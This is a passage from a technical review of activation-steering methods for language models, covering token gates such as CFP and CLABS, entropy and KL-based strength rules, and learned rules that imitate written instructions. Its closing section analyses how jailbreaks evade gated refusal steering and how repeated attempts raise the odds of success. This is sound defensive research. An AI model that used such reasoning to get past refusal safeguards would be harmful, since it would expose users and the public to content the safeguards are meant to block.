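Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), the threshold rule introduced at the start, steers the tokens with the lowest alignment $\langle h_t,u\rangle$ with the wanted direction $u$. Here, the budget determines the threshold. CFP requires only one dot product per token, but it cannot distinguish a single stray token from the start of a long drift.

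Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a memory. It first expresses alignment in standard deviations from its usual value $\mu$:

$$\hat s_t = \frac{\langle h_t,u\rangle-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The error is the distance from a target $s^*$, and a decaying average keeps track of past errors:

$$e_t=s^*-\hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t=(1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1}+\beta e_t.$$

The software then steers the token with probability

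$$p_t=\min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ \kappa_i\bar e_t+\kappa_p e_t+p_0\}\},$$

so a sum below 0 counts as 0 and a sum above 1 counts as 1. The base rate $p_0$ sets the budget, $\kappa_p$ sets the response to the current error and $\kappa_i$ sets the response to past errors. PID Steering uses similar feedback from layer to layer, while CLABS uses it from token to token. It never deletes text, as FASB does.

Eshraghi and colleagues use $s^*=0.75$, $\kappa_p=1.0$, $\kappa_i=0.2$ and $\beta=0.2$, which makes the memory about five tokens long. The example below uses these values with an invented base rate of 0.2. The text has been well aligned for a while, with an error of −0.5 at every token. The error then rises to 0.5, for a single token in one case and for every later token in the other. For simplicity, steering does not change the later errors.

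| Token | Brief dip: error | Steering probability | Sustained drift: error | Average error | Steering probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.64 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.14 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The dip results in 0.64 steered tokens on average and the drift in 3.46. Most of the difference arises because the drift has more misaligned tokens, which a gate without memory would also respond to. Memory adds only the rise from 0.64 to 0.73 during the drift, which would level off at 0.80 if the drift continued. In general, with these settings, CLABS responds about 17% more strongly to a constant error than to one of the same size that changes sign at every token.

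The settings also make CLABS less random than its name suggests. Since $\kappa_p$ is 1, the steering probability rises from 0 to 1 as alignment falls by about one standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, at least three fifths of the tokens fall outside that range and have a steering probability of exactly 0 or 1. CLABS then works much like CFP with a slightly random threshold that moves with the recent text.

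### When the feedback is stable

A gate that reacts to its own effects can overreact. It might steer hard, overshoot, stop, and then have to steer hard again. To find out when CLABS avoids this, Eshraghi and colleagues assume a simple linear response:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\phi\hat s_t+(1-\phi)s_0+g\,m_t+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, $s_0$ is the level without steering, $g$ is the effect of steering one token, and $m_t$ is 1 if the token is steered and 0 if not. With $a=\phi-g\kappa_p$, the feedback is stable if

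$$0\le a<1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0\le g\kappa_i<\frac{(2-\beta)(1+a)}{\beta}.$$

With the published settings, the right-hand side of the second condition is at least 9, so that condition holds for any plausible $g$. Only the first condition matters, and it requires $g$ to be no larger than $\phi$. If 60% of alignment carries over, steering one token must not raise the next token's alignment by more than 0.6 standard deviations. Eshraghi and colleagues don't estimate $\phi$ or $g$ for either model, so it is unclear whether their experiments met the first condition.

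Under these assumptions, the average error settles at a fixed value and the variation around it stays bounded. The fixed value is

$$e_{\text{ss}}=\frac{(1-\phi)(s^*-s_0)-g\,p_0}{1-\phi+g(\kappa_p+\kappa_i)}.$$

The memory term reduces this remaining error but cannot remove it, because old errors fade from the average. For example, with $\phi=0.6$, $g=0.3$, $s_0=0$ and $p_0=0.2$, it reduces the remaining error from 0.34 to 0.32.

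The proof also assumes that $p_t$ stays strictly between 0 and 1, which the published settings probably violate at most tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues claim this guarantee only for the linear model, not for real text generation. It covers the alignment score inside the model, not toxicity or fluency. It also does not imply that CLABS will beat other gates, because the formula holds $p_0$ fixed, while the experiments adjusted $p_0$ to meet each budget.

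### Results at equal budgets

CFP and CLABS competed with four other ways of spending the budget:

- **Random choice:** the coin flip of Stochastic Token Steering.
- **High entropy:** steer when the model was uncertain about the next token.
- **Rising entropy:** steer when that uncertainty has gone up since the previous token.
- **Low reconstruction error:** steer the tokens whose states the sparse autoencoder reproduces most accurately.

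CFP and CLABS produced the largest behaviour shift for every combination of model and target. At the smallest budgets, their shift was two to three times that of random choice and the entropy gates. The gap narrowed as the budget grew, which is unavoidable once nearly every token is steered. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS reached 89% to 92% of the full effect on the emotion targets.

Eshraghi and colleagues also steered Gemma away from toxicity while it responded to 200 everyday instructions. The win rates show how often each judge preferred the steered response to the unsteered one. All gates in the table had a budget of one half.

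| Rule | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 23.0 |
| Every token | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| Random choice | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| High entropy | 54.0% | 54.0% | 28.1 |
| Rising entropy | 50.8% | 55.0% | 29.4 |
| Low reconstruction error | 53.4% | 54.7% | 27.0 |
| CFP | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| CLABS | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |

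CLABS raised perplexity by less than 1 point, while choosing tokens at random raised it by more than 7. Results were similar on Llama, where perplexity was 21.4 without steering, 22.3 with CLABS and 27.8 with random choice.

These gaps may partly reflect how many tokens each method steered, as well as which ones. Eshraghi and colleagues tuned the gates on toxic prompts and report the actual share of steered tokens only for the behaviour tests. Everyday instructions contain little toxicity, so CFP and CLABS may have steered a smaller share of tokens on them, while random choice still steered half. An operator would welcome less steering on such prompts, but the budgets in this table would then be unequal.

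Two other results suggest that choosing which tokens to steer does help. When the aim was to add fear, the gates had many occasions to fire on everyday text, and CLABS still had a perplexity of 25.4, compared with 33.1 when tokens were chosen at random. In a shorter test on toxic prompts, where budgets did match, perplexity was 8.4 without steering, 8.6 with CLABS and 9.8 with a gate that fired at a constant rate.

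It is odd that steering away from toxicity would improve answers to harmless questions. The answers were poor to begin with, because neither model was trained to answer questions. When asked how US states got their names, Gemma replied both with and without CLABS that the 13 original colonies were named after British monarchs, which is wrong for most of them. A preference between two such answers is weak evidence about a capable assistant. CLABS also lost its advantage when steering toward emotions. At a budget of one half, it won 44.6% and 46.2% of comparisons when adding fear on Gemma, and 47.1% and 47.6% when adding sadness on Llama.

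The shorter test also examined the two parts of CLABS separately. Firing at a constant rate lowered toxicity by 0.12, using only past errors by 0.15, using only the current error by 0.21, and using both by 0.24. The spread between runs was 0.02 to 0.03, so the gain from adding past errors is small and not very certain. Most of the benefit comes from using the current token's alignment, which CFP also uses.

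### Would weaker steering of every token do as well?

Eshraghi and colleagues used one strength for all methods, the largest that kept text fluent on their tuning examples. Steering every token at that strength almost doubled perplexity on everyday instructions, so it was too high for that text. A lower strength at every token might have kept most of the behaviour shift and lost much less fluency, but the paper doesn't include this comparison in its main tests or appendices.

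A rough calculation shows why the choice of tokens matters. Suppose the effect of steering is proportional to its strength and the damage grows with the square of the strength, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* found for small strengths. Steering a random share $p$ of tokens at strength $\alpha$ then has the same effect as steering all of them at strength $p\alpha$, but the damage is proportional to $p\alpha^2$ rather than $p^2\alpha^2$. Steering a random half of the tokens therefore does twice as much damage as steering all of them for the same effect.

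A gate can make up for this by choosing tokens where steering works better. If a push has $k$ times the average effect on the chosen tokens, the gate beats weaker constant steering when

$$k>\frac{1}{\sqrt p}.$$

When half the tokens are steered, $k$ has to exceed 1.4, and CLABS achieved about 2 in the shorter toxicity test (0.24 against 0.12). The threshold rises to 2.2 at a fifth of the tokens and 3.2 at a tenth, so the reported advantage of two to three times at small budgets would be close to break-even. The calculation ignores saturation and assumes a push does equal harm at every token, although pushing an already aligned token may do more harm.

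Eshraghi and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison in the coin-flip study. When they steered every token at increasing strength, the effect levelled off, while perplexity stayed stable at first and then rose sharply. The best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, and they describe strength and share as substitutes. They write that sparse steering gives better fluency at the same behaviour shift, but they report no figures at matched shifts.

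The best evidence that gating works better than weaker constant steering is still the DSAS trade-off curves, because Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the strength of both. However, DSAS scales its steering strength continuously and doesn't fix the number of steered tokens. The CFP and CLABS results show that some tokens are better to steer than others, but not whether steering a few tokens is better than steering all of them more weakly.

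### Steering where the model is uncertain

The entropy gates come from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. Their idea is that a response can go wrong at the few points where the model is undecided between continuations. Entropy measures this indecision:

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. An entropy of 1 corresponds to about 2.7 equally likely tokens.

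Hu and colleagues train a second model to steer the first, instead of adding a vector. The second model estimates how good a response will be after each candidate token, and they multiply the token's probability by $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is that estimate and $\beta$ is the strength. A gate applies this only when entropy exceeds a threshold. Choosing tokens by high entropy worked better than choosing them at random, by position in the text or by attention patterns, and a threshold of around 1 worked best across models. The best results usually came from steering 20% to 80% of the tokens.

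They also varied the steering strength together with the share of tokens steered. When every token was steered, raising the strength did not reliably help and sometimes did harm, and strong steering of fewer tokens scored better. This is the closest direct evidence that sparse steering can beat dense steering at any strength, but the method changes token probabilities and not the model's internal state, so its side effects differ from those of steering vectors. Sparse steering also did not always score higher. With Qwen3 4B, GPT-4o rated the sparse version higher than the dense one for helpfulness (7.69 out of 10 against 7.18) but lower on harmful prompts (9.34 against 9.56).

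Entropy did much worse as a gate in *Right Token, Right Time*, perhaps partly because of a delay. The model's uncertainty about the next token can be computed only after the top layer, which is too late to steer layer 16 at the same token. The gates therefore used the entropy from one step earlier, so they steered just after the uncertain choice instead of just before it.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, avoid the delay by running the same token twice. Their method, Hyperbolic Entropy Steering (HEST), improves mathematical reasoning in these steps:

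1. The model processes a token as usual, and the software computes the entropy of its prediction.
2. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the software deletes the token's entries from the KV cache.
3. A small network maps the state to a point in a curved space, where it has learned to separate confident states from uncertain ones. The software moves the point a fixed distance towards confidence and finds a change to the state that produces this move.
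4. The model processes the token again with the changed state and picks the next token from the new prediction.

Zhang and colleagues note that the model is usually confident again one token later, which supports the idea that the delay made the other entropy gates less effective.

HEST steered a median of 0.8% to 3.0% of the tokens in a solution. Accuracy rose by 0.08 to 1.07 percentage points in all six combinations of three models and two sets of problems. On the full MATH test of 5,000 problems, the smallest model solved 134 problems it had previously got wrong and failed 86 it had got right. Adding a mean-difference vector at every token lowered accuracy in all six cases.

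Steering at the moments chosen by HEST's gate brought no improvement on average when the direction was fixed, random or reversed, even with the same size of change. These controls varied only the direction, so they do not show how much worse HEST's own direction would do at randomly chosen tokens.

Entropy works better for choosing which tokens to steer in mathematics than in toxicity, because high entropy in a proof may mean the model is about to make a mistake, while a model can produce an insult with very low entropy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that high-entropy tokens are not always the important ones.

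### Setting the strength from the predicted shift

Software can also run the model with and without steering at each token and compare the predictions. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, use this comparison to set the strength. If $P$ is the prediction without steering and $Q$ the prediction with steering, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between them:

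$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

It is zero if the predictions are identical. At token $t$, the software steers at a trial strength of 2, computes the divergence over the most likely tokens, and sets

$$\alpha_t=\min\bigl(D(P_t\,\|\,P_t^{\alpha=2}),\,2\bigr).$$

Suppose the aim is to make the model answer in Italian, and only two next words are possible, one English and one Italian. At the start, the model gives the English word a probability of 0.9, and trial steering lowers this to 0.2. The divergence is 1.15, so the software steers at strength 1.15. After a few Italian words, the English word has a probability of 0.2 even without steering, and trial steering lowers it to 0.1. The divergence is now 0.04, so steering almost stops.

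The rule thus limits the strength to 2 but not how far the prediction moves, and it steers most strongly at the tokens where steering changes the prediction most. It also takes a lot of compute, since each token can require a run without steering, a trial run and a run at the chosen strength.

In tests on Mistral 7B, Scalena and colleagues compared the dynamic rule with steering only the first token, steering every token equally, and lowering the strength steadily over the response. Steering only the first token rarely changed the language. In one case the model began with the Italian word "Due" (two) but continued in English, writing "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token at strength 4 produced Italian words without meaning. When the model had to write in another language and also be informal or unsafe, the dynamic rule gave the best balance of control and fluency in most cases.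 The strength it set usually fell sharply after the first few tokens, which fits the good results from steering opening blocks.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, describe their own rule as a simplified version of this one, but it works almost in reverse. From a list of possible strengths, the software picks

$$\alpha^*=\max\{\alpha : D(P\,\|\,P_\alpha)\le\varepsilon\},$$

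the largest strength that keeps the divergence within a limit $\varepsilon$. This does cap how far the prediction moves. With a limit of 0.5 in the Italian example, the software would have to steer below strength 2 at the first word, where the choice of language is still open. Later, with the response already in Italian, it could use the full strength. The cap protects fluency at the next token, but it permits the strongest pushes where they have the least immediate use, and those pushes still enter the KV cache.

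Zhao and colleagues applied the cap to agents that carry out tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. They built their steering vectors from the agent's past successes and failures on similar tasks. Their method raised Qwen3 8B's average score over four sets of tasks from 30.6 to 36.3, while ordinary contrastive steering lowered it to 22.8. The two methods differed in their vectors as well as their rules for strength, so the comparison doesn't show whether the cap caused the improvement. Finding the strength took about 130 milliseconds, and generation afterwards was no slower, so the software probably sets the strength once before each response instead of at every token.

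## Copying the way a written instruction steers

The last two rules compare a model's predictions with and without steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte make a similar comparison for a written instruction. They measure how the instruction changes the model's state at each token, then train a steering rule to make the same changes. Their starting point is that instructions often control a model better than steering vectors do, so a rule that copies an instruction's effects well might show what ordinary steering gets wrong.

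### What an instruction changes

Let $x$ be a question, $x'$ the same question with an instruction such as "flatter the user", and $y$ the response the model writes to $x'$. The software runs the same response after both prompts and subtracts the states:

$$\Delta_{l,t} = h_{l,t}(x', y) - h_{l,t}(x, y).$$

Both runs contain the same response, so the difference between them comes only from the instruction. That difference leaves out any effect the response has on its own. For example, a response that opens with flattery probably makes more flattery likely even without the instruction, so the instruction adds less.

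This version measures the instruction's cumulative effect up to layer $l$. A local version isolates the effect within one layer. It passes the instructed states from the layer below through layer $l$, but replaces the states of the instruction tokens with ones from a run without the instruction.

In Llama 3.2 3B, with an instruction to be sycophantic, $\Delta$ was large at some tokens of a response and near zero at others. Other traits and models showed the same pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte found the largest changes at sentence markers and at "branching points", where the response could turn towards the trait or away from it. For example, after a sentence that praises the user's opinion, the model could add more praise or raise an objection, whereas halfway through a stock phrase the next words are almost fixed.

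The effect also varied with depth. Some layers added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question, and these alternated with more active layers. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the study's single-layer steering used either the last layer with a large local effect or the layer after it. An operator might therefore find a good layer by measuring an instruction's effect at each layer instead of running a steering sweep. However, this evidence is weaker than nine independent cases would be, because seven of the nine used layer 16.

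### The learned rule

Constant steering would copy an instruction perfectly if two assumptions held: all its changes lie along one direction $z$, and they have the same size at every token. The measurements contradict the second assumption. Heyman and Vandeputte keep the first and assume that the size can be read from the token's state before steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h)=\max(0,\ w\cdot h+b).$$

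If $w\cdot h+b$ is 1.8 at a full stop and −0.4 at a token inside a phrase, the rule steers the full stop at 1.8 times the overall strength $\alpha$ and does not steer the other token. A linear read-out is plausible because how strongly a token attends to an instruction depends on how well its query matches the instruction's keys, and the weights $w$ can act as such a key.

Heyman and Vandeputte call these rules Prompt Steering Replacement models. The single-layer version can copy an instruction fully only if the instruction adds nothing in later layers. The all-layer version uses a separate $w$, $b$ and $z$ for each layer, and each layer works on a state that the layers below have already steered.

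For a persona, training takes four steps:

1. The model answers 20 questions under five instructions that ask for the trait, ten times each, which gives 1,000 responses. Another 1,000 come from instructions that ask for the opposite.
2. Language models score each response for the trait and for coherence, and the software discards responses where the instruction failed or the text was incoherent.
3. The software fits the rule with one of two objectives. Squared error makes the steered states match the instructed ones, in the steered layer and all later ones. Log-likelihood only makes the steered model assign a high probability to the response.
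4. A penalty applies if the values of $\lambda$ over a response add up to less than 1, which keeps the rule from switching itself off everywhere.

Because of step 2, the rule learns only from cases where the instruction worked, so it can work better than the instruction itself. If no instruction produces the behaviour, the rule has nothing to learn from.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained constant steering vectors with the same two objectives. Comparing these vectors with the new rule separates the effect of token-specific strength from the effect of training.

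### One layer or all layers

The persona test covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. For each method, a search found the steering strength at which responses averaged 80 out of 100 for coherence, and a judge scored the trait at that strength. A second comparison used the strength at which the steered responses were as coherent as responses written under an instruction. That standard must be stricter than 80, since every steering method got lower trait scores under it. Every row of the table except the mean-difference row gives results for squared-error training.

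| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, coherence 80 | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence 80 | Qwen2.5 7B, coherence 80 | Llama 3.2 3B, instruction's coherence | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction's coherence | Qwen2.5 7B, instruction's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant, mean difference | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant, trained | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
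| One layer, token-specific | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant, trained | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, token-specific | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | – | – | – | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

With one layer and a coherence of 80, token-specific strength added 10 to 12 points on every model. Training the vector added 33 and 39 points over the mean difference on the two Llama models, but on Qwen the trained constant vector did slightly worse than the mean difference.

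Steering all layers nearly closed the gap between constant and token-specific steering. At the same coherence as the written instruction, constant steering had an average trait score of 90.2 across the three models, and token-specific steering averaged 90.9. Constant steering scored higher on the smaller Llama and lower on the larger one, but with only 20 test questions per trait, differences of 3 to 5 points are weak evidence that either method is better. Constant steering seemed more prone to oversteering, where raising the strength lowers both coherence and the trait score.

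Heyman and Vandeputte got similar results from steering the question and response together and from steering only the response. With token-specific strength at one layer, steering the response alone scored 91.8, 99.1 and 87.2 at a coherence of 80, slightly higher than steering both. Steering both did better by at most 7 points, on the smaller Llama with the log-likelihood objective. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that text broke down at a much lower strength when they steered the whole prompt. They used the same vector for every set of tokens, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte trained a separate vector for each. The contrast fits Bao and colleagues' warning that the best direction depends on which tokens it will steer.

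### Do later layers redistribute a constant push?

To explain why constant steering works so well across all layers, Heyman and Vandeputte compared its effect on the states with the instruction's. If $\Delta^{X}$ is the change made by some steering method, its relative error is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta-\Delta^{X}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

The error is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a model without steering. Single-layer steering raised the error above 1 at the steered layer, so the states there were further from the instructed ones than without steering. In later layers, the error fell below 1. Constant steering of all layers had a low error, and token-specific steering of all layers had the lowest. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, token-specific steering was closer to the instructed states from layer 10 onwards than a differently worded instruction for the same trait.

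Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the effect of a constant steering vector to the tokens that an instruction would have affected. In one example, they added the same vector to every token at layer 16, and by layer 26 the changes had begun to resemble the instruction's uneven pattern. Since the vector was the same at every token, the unevenness must come from the model's own layers, which amplify the change at some tokens and dampen it at others.

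The reason the result resembles an instruction is less clear. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model may tend to return to its usual way of working. Another possibility is that training may have selected vectors that produce this pattern, since the squared-error objective rewards it. Testing untrained vectors in the same way would help to separate the two explanations. The comparison also uses responses written under the instruction, so it does not show whether the states stay close when the steered model writes its own text.

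The spike above 1 may come partly from how the error is measured. Suppose an instruction moves one token by 4 and another by 0.1, and constant steering moves both by 2 in the same direction. The relative errors are 0.5 and 19, so if the software averages them over tokens, the token that the instruction hardly moved dominates the average.

Different steering vectors can produce similar states. When all layers were steered, the vectors for constant and token-specific steering pointed in quite different directions, even in layers where both methods reproduced the instructed states well. Training fits the vectors for all layers together, so the vector in one layer can compensate for the vector in another. A layer's learned vector therefore does not show what the instruction does in that layer.

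### Other evidence with all layers steered

Two other studies found a clear advantage for token-specific strength when steering every layer. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the steering vectors fixed and learn a linear read-out in each layer that sets the strength for each token. Unlike in the rule above, the strength can be negative, which steers in the opposite direction. They train the read-outs on about ten example responses per task, using log-likelihood. Average accuracy over 11 tasks was 86.5% with token-specific strength and 65.1% with constant strength on Qwen2.5 7B, and 88.0% and 74.4% on Llama 3.1 70B.

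The constant in that comparison was one strength, chosen by a search and used in every layer. The learned rule could set the strength separately for each layer and token, so some of its advantage may come from adjusting to the layer. Heyman and Vandeputte's constant vectors had a trained length in each layer, which may be why the gap was much smaller in their comparison.

The benefit of varying steering strength by token seems to depend on the task. Constant strength did about as well for positive sentiment (86.0% against 87.5%) and better for ornate vocabulary (81.8% against 77.0%), but much worse at making the model reason step by step (42% against 76%) or translate (43% against 65%). Sentiment and vocabulary can apply throughout a response, whereas reasoning and translation require different things at different points. In the clearest case, Hsu and colleagues made a model write one field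 of a structured response with positive sentiment and another with negative sentiment while copying a third unchanged, which no constant strength can do.

When Hsu and colleagues replaced the steering vectors with random directions, constant steering of Qwen2.5 7B scored 32.0%, but token-specific steering with learned strengths scored 72.4%, more than constant steering with proper vectors. Training evidently set the strengths in a pattern that produced the desired text, even though the directions had no intended meaning. High accuracy after log-likelihood training is therefore weak evidence that the learned strengths reflect when the concept is relevant.

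Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) trained similar read-outs on nine models in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, to control the response language and behaviours such as formality or humour. Steering with these read-outs beat steering at a constant strength by 1.3 to 21.9 points, though the constant was again one number for all layers. The read-outs acted mainly at particular tokens and layers, although they were not trained to copy an instructed model's states.

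Even so, token-specific strength brought the steered states closer to those of an instructed model. The average gap along the steering vector was 8.1 with token-specific strength, 12.5 with constant strength and 11.9 without steering. Token-specific strength was also closest on two other measures, one of predictions and one of the overall spread of states. These results independently support Heyman and Vandeputte's view that successful steering resembles an instruction, but they don't show that the resemblance causes the success.

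### Where one direction is not enough

AxBench, a benchmark for inserting concepts into responses, tests a much wider range of targets, with 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models. Its score, from 0 to 2, combines the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the question. On the 2B model, token-specific steering of all layers with squared-error training scored 0.871, the constant version 0.783 and a written instruction 0.731. On the 9B model, token-specific steering scored 1.120, the constant version 1.053 and a written instruction 1.075.

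The improvement over the instruction came from stronger expression of the concept. On the 2B model, the concept score rose from 0.72 to 1.06, while relevance fell from 1.76 to 1.43. Token-specific strength did not always help. With one layer and squared error, it made almost no difference on the 9B model (0.900 against 0.903). With all layers and log-likelihood, it scored lower than constant strength on the 2B model (0.690 against 0.792).

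The harder test used format instructions from IFEval, such as writing a title or avoiding commas. Here the software steered only the response, and the overall strength stayed at 1. The table gives the percentage of responses that met the requirement after log-likelihood training. The prompt included the instruction only in the last row.

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
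|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| One layer, constant | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One layer, token-specific | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, constant | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, token-specific | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Constant steering at one layer hardly worked. When all layers were steered, token-specific strength still beat constant steering by 32 and 22 points on the Gemma models, but constant steering won on Mistral. The near-tie on personas therefore doesn't extend to every behaviour. A likely reason is that a title belongs in one place, while flattery can appear almost anywhere.

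For several of these instructions, the squared error barely fell during training. Pushing along one direction per layer, at any strength, could not reproduce the instruction's effect on the states. Training on log-likelihood usually gave better results because the model only has to produce the right text, but it could reduce coherence. On Gemma 2 9B with all layers steered, outputs followed the format about equally often under both objectives (71.9% and 71.3%), but coherence was 82.3 with log-likelihood and 95.1 with squared error.

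Some format instructions also contain a number or a phrase, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector for "sections" cannot supply. With these five types of instruction excluded, token-specific steering of all layers beat the written instruction on three of the four models. Zhu and Zhu give another reason to expect trouble with complicated instructions. In OLMo 3 7B, as an added instruction grew longer, steering one token generally matched it less well at the output of attention.

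The two methods can be combined. Adding single-layer token-specific steering to the written instruction raised success rates from 62–86% to 83–93% and lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points.

### Which tokens deserve the push?

Eshraghi and colleagues use gates that favour the least aligned tokens, reasoning that steering there should change the text most. Heyman and Vandeputte's rule favours tokens where an instruction would have acted, and these can be different tokens. A full stop after a flattering sentence may already have an aligned state, so the first rule would skip it, yet an instruction might act strongly there because the next sentence is still open. Conversely, the first rule would favour a misaligned token halfway through a fixed phrase, even though steering it can hardly change the next word.

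The disagreement is about what a gate should learn, since the same kind of formula can serve both views. In *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) also compute a strength between 0 and 1 from a linear read-out of each token's state. But they train the gate on desirable and undesirable examples and penalize any steering of the desirable ones, so it learns to correct undesirable states. Zhu and Zhu's results suggest a third answer, steering only the first few tokens and letting the effect carry forward.

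The format test includes a nearly direct comparison. One of its baselines, an earlier single-layer method, pushes each token until its component along the steering vector reaches the level typical of successful responses, so the least aligned tokens get the largest push. It succeeded on 29.0%, 39.1%, 19.8% and 30.8% of the prompts for the four models, in the order of the table. Heyman and Vandeputte's single-layer rule scored far higher when trained with log-likelihood. When trained with squared error, which copies the instructed states, it scored 29.3%, 39.0%, 22.3% and 47.5%, about the same as the baseline on three of the four models. Most of its advantage in this test therefore came from training for the right text, not from imitating the instruction more faithfully. The methods also used different vectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of tokens.

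The fixed-budget design of Eshraghi and colleagues could settle the question if it included a gate based on an instruction. At each token, the software would run the model on the text so far with and without the instruction, and steer if the results differed by more than a threshold tuned to the budget. This would be too slow for ordinary use, but it would identify the tokens the instruction affects most without a learned read-out. The other gates would steer at the least aligned tokens, random tokens or the opening tokens.

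The test would need to match the actual size of each change to the state, because Eshraghi and colleagues' limits on the component allow larger changes at poorly aligned tokens. It should use both mean-difference and trained vectors, in case each suits a different gate. It should also cover both a behaviour to remove, such as toxicity, and one to add in a particular place, such as a title, since the best tokens may differ between the two.

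Their entropy gates also fire at choices unrelated to the target behaviour, so they are not a substitute. If the instruction-based gate outperformed the others when one layer was steered but only matched them when every layer was steered, that would support the idea that later layers redistribute the push. The choice of tokens would then matter mainly to operators who steer a single layer.

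## Adversarial prompts and the mistakes of a gate

Most of the harmful requests in the tests so far are explicit. Gadgil and colleagues reworded their prompts, and the prompts in MASK pressure the model to lie, but neither set was written to get past a defence. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it answers anyway.

A jailbreak can defeat gated refusal steering in two ways. The gate may fail to detect the harmful request and stay closed, or it may open but the steering may be too weak to cause a refusal. Loosening the gate to catch more disguised requests also makes it open on more harmless ones.

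### What a missed request costs

Let $C_0$ be the share of harmful requests that the model complies with when unsteered, $C_1$ the share when steered, and $r$ the share of harmful requests that open the gate. With the gate in place, the model complies with

$$C = r\,C_1 + (1-r)\,C_0.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering cuts a model's compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 5%. If the gate catches 95% of plain harmful requests, compliance on them is $0.95\times 5 + 0.05\times 40 = 6.75\%$. If it catches only 60% of disguised requests, compliance on those is 19%. Missed requests account for 16 of those 19 points, so stronger steering could remove at most the other 3.

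Constant steering applies to every request, so it would leave compliance at 5% in both cases, provided the vector works equally well on disguised requests. If the vector lowered compliance with disguised requests only to 20%, constant steering would leave it at 20% and the gate at 28%.

The 19% is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the unsteered model complies equally often with the requests the gate catches and those it misses. Both the gate and the model's own refusals depend on how harmful a request looks in the model's internal state, so a disguise that works on one may well work on the other. If the unsteered model complied with 60% of the missed requests and 27% of the caught ones, its average would still be 40%, but the gated model's average would be 27% instead of 19%.

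A determined user can also try again. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 40% of the time under constant steering and 88% of the time with the gate that catches 60%.

The main reason to use a gate is to avoid steering harmless requests. If steering makes the model refuse 90% of them, a gate that opens on 2% of them reduces the refusal rate to 1.8%. But when harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that get steered are still harmless. Among 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, this gate would steer about 2,000 harmless requests and at most 100 harmful ones.

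### Strength that depends on the prompt

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, replace the switch with a strength computed from the prompt's state at its last token. They measure two positions, both relative to the average state $\mu$ of harmful requests that the model answered. The rejection direction $d_R$ points from there towards harmful requests that the model refused, and the harmfulness direction $d_H$ points towards harmless requests that it answered. Each position sets one strength through a straight line with upper and lower limits:

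$$\lambda_R = w_R\,(h-\mu)\cdot d_R + b_R, \qquad \lambda_H = w_H\,(h-\mu)\cdot d_H + b_H.$$

The software then adds $\lambda_R v_R + \lambda_H v_H$ at every layer and token, where $v_R$ pushes towards refusal and $v_H$ towards compliance.

Jailbreaks that lie further from refusal need a stronger push, but harmless prompts can lie far from refusal too, so the first position alone would not be enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average first position of the attacks ranged from −26 to −75, and that of three harmless sets from −41 to −51. The second position separated them, with attacks between −13 and −26 and harmless prompts between 5 and 19. Harmless prompts therefore receive a stronger push towards compliance, which offsets the push towards refusal. According to the paper's formula, the two vectors are parallel, so the method steers along one line and uses two measurements to set the net strength.

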